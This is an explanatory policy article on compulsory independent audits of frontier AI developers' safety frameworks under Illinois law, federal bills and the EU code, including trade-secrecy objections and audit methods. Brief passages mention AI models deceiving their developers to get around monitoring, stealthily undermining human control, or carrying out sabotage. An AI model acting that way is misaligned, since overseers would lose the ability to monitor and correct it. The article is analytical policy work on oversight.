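# Mandatory third-party compliance review of frontier AI safety frameworks and the trade-secrecy objections to it

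## What safety frameworks, compliance reviews and trade secrets are

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A compliance review is an independent check of whether the company does what its framework, or a law about it, requires. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such reviews, with yearly audits of the largest developers starting in 2028. A common objection is that reviewers would have to see trade secrets. The strength of this objection depends on what reviewers must examine and who else may see it afterwards.

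### Inside a safety framework

In most frameworks, the company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, sets safeguards for them and states the conditions for releasing a model that has them. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes thresholds as triggers for further assessment, stronger safeguards or a pause by the developer.

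Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains all of these parts in 20 pages. Its main thresholds are five "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. The other two concern AI research itself. A model reaches one if it has substantially sped up AI progress, and the other if it can do the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost. Google also tracks two lower levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons. A model reaches the other when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google cannot rule out that it could undermine human control.

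Google runs "early warning evaluations" before the first outside release of each new frontier model. It sets an alert threshold for each critical level, and a model that crosses the threshold may reach that level before the next full assessment. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that real users would probably add. A later version of a model gets another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities and Google believes these could materially undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks.

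The safeguards are divided into security measures and deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could remove every other protection. Google grades these measures on a scale from the research organization RAND. It recommends level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that automates it. For the three misuse thresholds, it recommends its own "level 2+", which adds defenses against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. Deployment measures limit what people can do with a deployed model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and suspending accounts.

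If a new model reaches the cyberattack threshold, Google's staff build safeguards, try to break them and write up the remaining risk, together with a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use). An internal governance body must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the model can go to outside users. The model's weights must also have the recommended security protection, or Google must "otherwise assess" that their protection is adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies give similar models. When judging the remaining risk, Google may also consider whether a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards.

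A safety framework contains some rules that are much easier to check than others. An outsider can establish whether an assessment took place before release. Whether risk was "acceptable" is a judgment, and an outsider can confirm that the right people made it without learning whether they judged well.

The frameworks against which compliance would be judged also change often. Google's went through four editions in 23 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Anthropic issued nine versions of its equivalent between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet that framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks,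 which calls for stronger safeguards.

Some developers now keep their legal compliance documents separate from the documents that contain their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, is its official framework under California law, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is explicitly voluntary, and the company addresses legal duties that differ from it in separate documents. A reviewer therefore has to decide at the outset which document, and which version of it, to check the company against. If the reviewer uses only the legal document, a company could break a commitment that appears only in the voluntary one and still pass the review.

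### Four activities that are easy to confuse

| Activity | Question | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Does the developer do what its framework, or the law, requires? | An independent outside reviewer |
| Adequacy review | Would the framework keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it? | Outside experts or the developer |
| Model evaluation | What can this model do, and what does it tend to do? | The developer or outside testers |
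| Internal audit | Do the company's teams follow its rules, and do the rules work? | The company's own staff |

The distinction between the first two comes from Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a practical guide to voluntary reviews. They reserve the word "audit" for checks against legal duties, which tend to be more formal. Other writers use it more broadly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it to mean both verifying a company's safety claims and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards, so an audit in their sense also covers much of the question of adequacy.

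A developer can comply fully with a safety framework that fails to catch a dangerous model. In an invented example, a developer's framework requires a test of hacking ability before every release, and extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80%. The new model scores 70%. The reviewer finds that staff ran the test on time, recorded the score correctly and got the required signature, so the developer passes the compliance review. But the test consists of short puzzles, and staff ran it without the software tools that any real attacker would attach to the model. With those tools, the model can break into well-defended networks.

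Real frameworks can lead to the same result. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, praises Google's latest edition but calls the definition of the stealth threshold "notably vague" and complains that the governance section does not name who can block a deployment. It is hard to show that a company has broken a rule that doesn't say who makes the decision.

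Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. The 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may be right, but the change also makes the policy easier to comply with on this point. Outsiders would therefore learn less from a clean compliance review now than they would have a year earlier, however rigorous the reviewer.

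A company can also breach its framework in a way that hardly matters for safety. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses in its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that these lapses posed no more than minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. Its account is plausible and it deserves credit for its candor, but the same company wrote the rule, found the breach, judged how serious it was and then relaxed the rule.

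Internal audit in general has this weakness, which is the main reason for wanting an outside reviewer. At least once a year, Google reviews both the "appropriateness" of its framework and its own "adherence" to it, which are the right things to review. OpenAI also has internal compliance reviews and a yearly assessment. But Homewood and colleagues point out that people outside a company may doubt the reliability of checks by its own teams, and that employees sometimes tell an independent reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management.

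Outside testing alone does not fill this gap. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their independent findings could be excellent evidence for a compliance review, but someone would still have to compare them with what OpenAI had promised. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction by leaving regulatory compliance out of its guidance on third-party assessments.

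### Trade secrets and the three recipients

In the United States, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets two conditions for a trade secret, and most states have closely similar laws. First, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Second, the information must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Unlike a patent, a trade secret requires no registration and has no fixed term, so protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

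The law requires only reasonable secrecy measures, so a company can tell its employees, suppliers and lawyers what they need to know and keep its protection if it binds them to confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential acquirers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. "Disclosure" can therefore mean three different things.

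**A bound reviewer** receives information under a contract that limits its use and forbids passing it on. In law the secret normally survives.

When a regulator receives a trade secret under a statute, whether the information remains a trade secret depends on what the agency may do with it afterwards, and above all on whether the law exempts it from public-records requests.

**The public** has no duty to keep the information confidential. Publication ends its secrecy, and no later order can restore it.

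A sound objection to publishing information may therefore be a weak objection to letting a reviewer see it. For example, a reviewer may need the records of how often a company's filters miss requests for help with a weapon. A regulator may need the reviewer's finding and enough detail to question it, while the public may need to know only whether the filters met the company's own standard.

Developers already share different information with different recipients. Anthropic redacts parts of its published risk reports to protect details about its training methods and the organizations it works with. Google aims to inform governments, subject to confidentiality, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a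 summary or redacted version to everyone else.

A confidentiality contract lets a developer sue after a leak, but that helps little if a rival already has the method. Some information is also dangerous to spread regardless of its commercial value, such as a description of a flaw in a safeguard, which helps attackers. Security and trade secrecy are separate reasons for withholding information, and a developer who cites one has not shown that the other applies.

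### From voluntary promises to state law

The research organization METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December, and Google in May 2024. That same month, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish such frameworks. By May 2025, twelve companies had done so.

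Homewood and colleagues count only two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, that had voluntarily committed to commissioning third-party compliance reviews. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer chooses the reviewer, the scope and how much to publish, and can withdraw the commitment in the next version of its policy.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and legislators later amended it. According to the law firm Cooley, the two laws have much the same core: a published framework, assessments of catastrophic risk, reports of serious safety incidents and enforcement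 by the attorney general. California also protects whistleblowers, and New York makes large developers register certain details and help pay for the scheme. Neither state requires an independent audit. If a developer in California ignores its own framework, the attorney general therefore has to learn of the violation from an incident, an employee or the company's own reports.

Legislators in both states had considered closing that gap. California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024, would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, chiefly because it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. Audits were not his stated objection. For part of 2025, SB 53 contained a clause requiring audits from 2030, but legislators removed it before the final vote. New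 York's RAISE Act also began with a yearly audit requirement, which was not in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. The bill texts don't show whether legislators removed the audits because of cost, a shortage of qualified auditors or worry about trade secrets.

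## What the laws and bills require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, requires a third-party audit that the California and New York laws do not. No federal law requires such an audit yet, but bills in Congress would introduce outside review, and some would also have the reviewers judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The European Union calls for outside testing of models but lets companies review their own compliance.

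### The Illinois audit

The Act requires audits only of "large" frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup that trains an equally capable model on investors' money and sells little does not need an audit, but it must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

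The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to commission an audit begin on January 1, 2028. For a company that first qualifies as large around or after that date, the audit duty starts 90 days after it qualifies. Large companies must hire an auditor each year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports might not appear until 2029.

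The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10 of the Act. That covers more than the framework. Under Section 10, a large developer must:

- write, publish and comply with a framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with the reasons for it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
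- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework.

Most of these requirements are procedural, and an auditor can check them using dated documents. The ban on misleading statements, however, gives an Illinois auditor a reason to check whether the company's safety claims are true, even though it exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. If a company has announced that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor who takes the ban seriously has to look at the test results behind the announcement.

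The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must also describe and explain any material deviations, including the reasons for them, and recommend any improvements the auditor has identified. The Illinois General Assembly defined neither "substantially" nor "material", and it told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. Anthropic's evaluation that ran three days past its deadline, which the company disclosed in 2024, would hardly prevent a finding of substantial compliance, while releasing a model with no evaluation at all surely would. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether a deviation is material in cases such as a test that staff ran on time but without the techniques needed to draw out the model's full ability. Neither the Act nor any court has yet resolved such cases.

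The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior people to carry out its obligations and given them real power to do so. This may be the most useful part, because the auditor has to examine who can stop a release even where the framework leaves that unclear. The rest of the report covers the audit's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the names of the staff and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

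Penalties depend on severity and go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for them. Violations include failing to have an audit done, to publish or send a required document, or to comply with the company's own framework. An unfavorable audit is not a violation, but the attorney general can use any material deviations listed in the report to start an investigation.

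These penalties are small for the developers concerned. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for one with $10 billion it is 0.01%. The Act does not penalize each day of a continuing violation separately, except for a $1,000 daily penalty for violating a registration requirement. A developer that found an audit inconvenient could afford the fine. It is more likely to worry about how customers, investors and the press would react to a lawsuit over skipping the audit.

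### What the Illinois audit leaves out

The audit covers Section 10, and the duty to report serious incidents is in Section 15. A developer must tell the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. One example is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

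An auditor need not check whether the developer made the incident reports required by Section 15. That section overlaps with Section 10 because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. If the framework promises that a security team will review every suspected incident within a day, the auditor can check whether the team did so. But if the team reviewed an incident, recognized it as reportable and told nobody outside the company, the developer may have complied with Section 10 while violating Section 15. The attorney general can penalize the failure to report if someone reveals it.

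A larger gap is that Section 10 sets no level of safety. It requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce risk, the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal use. It does not specify what risk is too high, what tests a model must pass or what safeguards a company must install. If a framework requires the chief executive to "consider" the test results before each release, the company complies with that part of its framework even if the chief executive considers results showing that a model can help a novice make a nerve agent and releases the model anyway.

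The Act also gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks, because it penalizes them for breaking their own commitments but sets no minimum for what those commitments must be. Developers must publish and justify every material change, which discourages them from weakening a framework later, since journalists and rival companies would notice if one deleted its firmest commitments shortly before an audit. This requirement offers less protection when a developer's first framework is already vague.

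The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs step by step with a model's help seems to fall outside this list, as does large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, for which Google's framework has a threshold. A developer that keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary policy could therefore leave both subjects out of the document the auditor examines.

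### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The main federal proposal of the summer, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have addressed the missing safety standard, but only for the very largest companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and five cosponsors introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Its first layer is a yearly compliance audit, with wording very close to the Illinois Act's, including the phrase "substantially complied" and the list of report contents. Its second layer is an adequacy review by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license.

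| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million in the last calendar year | Over $50 million in three years | Over $5 billion in three years |
| Spending on AI development | No threshold | At least $1 billion in three years | At least $10 billion in three years |
| Question for the reviewer | Has the developer substantially complied with Section 10? | Has the developer substantially complied with its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
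| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | A report at least every six months |
| Start | January 1, 2028 | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first license for an IVO able to take on the work |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

All three apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because of its spending threshold, the bill would require a compliance audit for a developer that had spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned $80 million, but the Illinois Act would not. The bill's daily penalties are also much heavier. A developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe $30 million.

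The federal audit tests compliance only with the developer's framework, while the Illinois audit also covers the model reports and the ban on false statements. But the federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk fills a gap in the Illinois definition by covering help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available.

The IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation sufficient to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It therefore sets no ceiling on risk. Suppose an assessor values a model's benefits at $500 billion and sees a 1% chance that it causes $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model would pass on a simple calculation, although few people would accept that gamble. The test is still far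 more demanding than checking whether a company did what it promised, because the assessor has to form a view of the danger.

After each assessment, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it has carried out, or will carry out, the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report again within seven days.

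The bill is less clear about what happens to a developer that rejects the IVO's advice. It penalizes a developer that hires no IVO, denies it access or fails to answer its report, but sets no separate penalty for a poor assessment. Regulations would specify when corrections become compulsory. The one strong consequence applies in emergencies, when an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day.

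Nearly everything in this scheme depends on the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and for IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, fairly criticizes the bill for creating this post in a single line of its definitions. The adequacy reviews cannot begin until the Under Secretary has written the rules and licensed an IVO with the capacity to do them. Until then, the largest developers would undergo only compliance audits.

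The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the bill gives no power to lower them. This is odd, because the bill lists better algorithms among the reasons for changing the thresholds. If better algorithms let developers train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the sensible response would be to lower it.

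### The dispute over state law

Much of the fight over the federal proposals was about whether they would block state laws like the one in Illinois. In June, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, opposed it because it left too many issues uncovered, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

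In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on the Institute for Law & AI website, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which took its frontier AI provisions from that draft, had a narrower clause. It would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could have kept general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for children, and rules for state purchasing. Rep. Trahan's office described the clause as "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois laws. The sponsors evidently meant it to reach the Illinois audit, although the word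 "new" could be read to spare laws already in force.

Supporters of the bill mainly argued for uniform rules. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, said he wanted one set of transparency and safety standards instead of fifty different ones. Another supporter quoted there welcomed the link to research spending, which would spare smaller companies the paperwork. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, also praised the bill's focus on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

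Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, gave a different reason in remarks that Capitol Releases published. He argued that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real-world results, could keep up.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weak for audits, at least for now, because only Illinois requires one. The Illinois Act also lets a developer comply by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has recognized as equivalent. The complaint would be stronger if several states required audits with different scopes, so that a company had to pay for three or four examinations of the same framework each year. A federal law could prevent this without lowering standards if it set a minimum and let companies use one audit to satisfy every state that accepted it.

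Illinois recognizes a federal rule only if it requires independent third-party audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The Illinois audit does not cover the duty to report incidents under Section 15, so the condition, read literally, requires a federal audit to cover more than the Illinois audit does. The audit in the July bill covered only the framework and might not have met the condition.

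Developers have pushed for weaker requirements. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that passing a weak law could forestall a stronger one.

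### Congress and the White House in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act did not pass in its July form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined her on it. The revision may have dropped some details of the July text, including its compliance audit.

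By early December, there were two competing bills alongside the revised one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ most in who would conduct the reviews and what would follow from them.

**The revised FRONTIER Act** still relies on IVOs. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

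**The MONITOR Act**, from Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, also uses IVOs but would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, so an unfavorable review could delay a release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

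A developer could pass a compliance audit under the SAFE AI Act's standards and the government could still stop its model, because the developer would not set those standards. This answers the main criticism of the Illinois approach. It also requires the government to know what a safe model looks like and to keep that knowledge current as the technology changes, which is the difficulty Freedman raised against detailed rules.

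Hashim and colleagues say that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. If one of the bills passed, the Illinois audit would probably continue alongside the federal reviews. A developer could use federal compliance in place of the Illinois duties only if the state accepted the federal scheme as equivalent. That could be difficult under the SAFE AI Act, because an evaluation by federal employees is hard to describe as an independent third-party audit. A developer with federal evaluators in its offices all year might therefore still have to hire an auditor for Illinois.

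The White House has meanwhile obtained a promise of audits without legislation. On December 3, the chairs of its AI task force and company leaders agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses the deadline, or hires an auditor and shows it very little, therefore breaks no law. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If they meet the deadline, auditors will be at work a year before the Illinois duty begins, and the state's first audits could draw on their experience.

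### The European Union

Lawmakers in several countries now seem to agree that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. The European Union shares this approach but uses third parties differently.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

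Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to the testing done by their own staff. There are two main exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

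The European code requires the company itself to assess, at least once a year, whether it is keeping to its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. The outside evaluators do not check the company's adherence. A developer could therefore follow the code in full without undergoing the kind of review that Illinois requires.

The EU gives its regulator stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with the power to require access to the model and its source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, a hundred times the highest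 penalty for a single violation in Illinois. But the Commission chooses when to use these powers, so a developer might go years without an outside check of its compliance, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year.

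## How a framework is turned into checks

An Illinois auditor has to report whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, but most frameworks are written in general terms. The auditor must first turn them into questions it can answer using documents, interviews or tests. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this: grading each commitment as the company wrote it, translating the commitments into controls, and scoring the maturity of the company's processes.

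### Three methods

Grading the commitments as written is the cheapest method. The reviewer lists them and marks each one as a pass or a fail, or adds a middle grade such as "partially compliant". Readers can match the results line by line to the public framework. But many commitments have several fair readings. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a commitment to seek internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities. A lenient reviewer might accept one email to a friendly academic on the night before release, while a strict one might expect written comments from several experts and a reply to each. The two would give opposite grades on the same evidence, and the company would learn little from a fail about what to fix.

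To use controls, the company or a firm it hires starts with an objective, an outcome required to keep the commitment. It then finds or designs controls that should produce that outcome. Homewood and colleagues suggest five controls for keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release, including having two named staff monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats it covers every quarter, and holding a meeting about it after each release. The controls must be running before the review begins. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and reports any deviations and doubts.

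Auditors in finance and technology commonly check companies against specific controls. Staff find a control easier to follow than a general promise, and when a control fails, the company can see what to fix. But writing the controls costs money, the company may have to rewrite them for the next review, and rigid controls can slow its response to a new danger.

A company could also pass all five controls with an inaccurate safety case, if the two monitors never read it and the meetings cover other things. The reviewer must therefore judge whether the controls, taken together, would achieve the objective. A developer that writes its own controls also has an incentive to make them easy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria instead of merely confirming the company's, and to protect those criteria against gaming. It makes sense for the company to draft the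 controls, because it knows its own systems, and for the reviewer to add to them before testing starts.

Maturity scoring rates each process on a scale, usually with five levels. Homewood and colleagues apply it to a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1 the company does little or no forecasting. At level 3 it has a fully described process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions. At level 5 its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can reproduce the accuracy scores. The company complies if it reaches a target level, often level 3.

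This method suits work too complicated to describe accurately with a yes-or-no answer, and it shows which part of a process lags. It is also expensive, and it can encourage continual refinement of processes over a single fix that would solve the problem. Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels when compliance depends on only one of them.

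Controls are the best default for a yearly legal audit, but grading as written is good enough for duties that are already precise, such as publishing a report by a certain date.

### One commitment from start to finish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a commitment about models that only its own staff use. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis of the new model within 30 days. The relevant risks are sabotage by a model with wide access to important systems, and the automation of research.

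An Illinois auditor might never test this commitment, because it is in Anthropic's voluntary policy and not in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote for legal requirements. The voluntary policy provides for a separate third-party review about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its main procedural commitments but does not assess substantive outcomes.

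The objective might be that outsiders learn of an unusually risky internal model within 30 days of Anthropic recognizing the risk. Four illustrative controls, which are not Anthropic's own, could support it.

| Control | Test |
|---|---|
| Staff keep a register of every model in internal use, with the date of first use | Compare the register with access and computing logs, and look for missing models |
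| A named officer decides within ten days of first use whether the model's risks are significantly greater, and records the reasons | Read every decision beside the test results and staff memos that existed on that date |
| Staff track the 30-day deadline from the date of the decision | Compare the dates of decision and publication |
| Someone who did not draft the public analysis checks it against the internal one | Compare the two versions and look for missing findings |

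The officer's decision is the hardest part to test, because the 30-day period for the analysis starts only when Anthropic makes its own determination, and no analysis is due if it never makes one. For regular risk reports, however, the policy requires Anthropic to cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A reviewer can look for such use in the logs, whatever the officer decided.

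A recent case shows how much can depend on a company's own determination. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A document about its newest model, dated the day before, concluded that the model had not met the threshold, and Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true.

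Under the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. In the policy's example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year by a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in a year. The normal rate is an estimate of what progress would have been without much help from AI. A procedural reviewer can establish who made the determination, when, and from what analysis, but can hardly judge whether the company should have made it three months earlier.

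### When a lapse is material

In a hypothetical case, a new model enters internal use on March 1. On March 10, the safety team writes a memo concluding that the model's risks significantly exceed those of every model the company has publicly analyzed. The responsible officer signs the formal determination on April 20, and the company publishes its analysis on May 15. The company met its 30-day deadline if the period began with the signature, 25 days before publication, but was 36 days late if it began with the memo, 66 days before publication.

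The reviewer should find out what happened between the memo and the signature. If nobody ran further tests or raised a doubt, the company had in effect made its determination on March 10, and the officer's delay only postponed the deadline. If staff spent those weeks on more tests with mixed results, April 20 is the fair starting date.

The officer missed the ten-day limit in both versions. That alone does not breach the framework, because whoever wrote the controls set the limit. A failed control can be evidence that the company broke a commitment, but the reviewer still has to show which one.

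Financial auditors generally treat an error as material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A reviewer can apply a similar test here. If the officer simply failed to act on the memo, the lapse is a material deviation, because for 36 days longer than the policy allows, outsiders had no warning of a model that the company's own experts considered riskier than any it had described. If the company had instead published 33 days after a prompt determination, the three extra days would hardly have changed anyone's view of the risk, and the reviewer could record them as minor. A pattern of such delays would be more serious, because it would suggest that nobody was tracking the deadline.

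Of the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in 2024, the incomplete tests deserve more attention than the late evaluation. The techniques missing from the tests included having the model reason step by step and keeping the best of several attempts. Both can raise a score, so a test without them can miss a model that has crossed a threshold. A reviewer would want to know how close the scores came to the threshold, because the omission is material if they were just below it but changes little if they were far below.

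### What a sample can show

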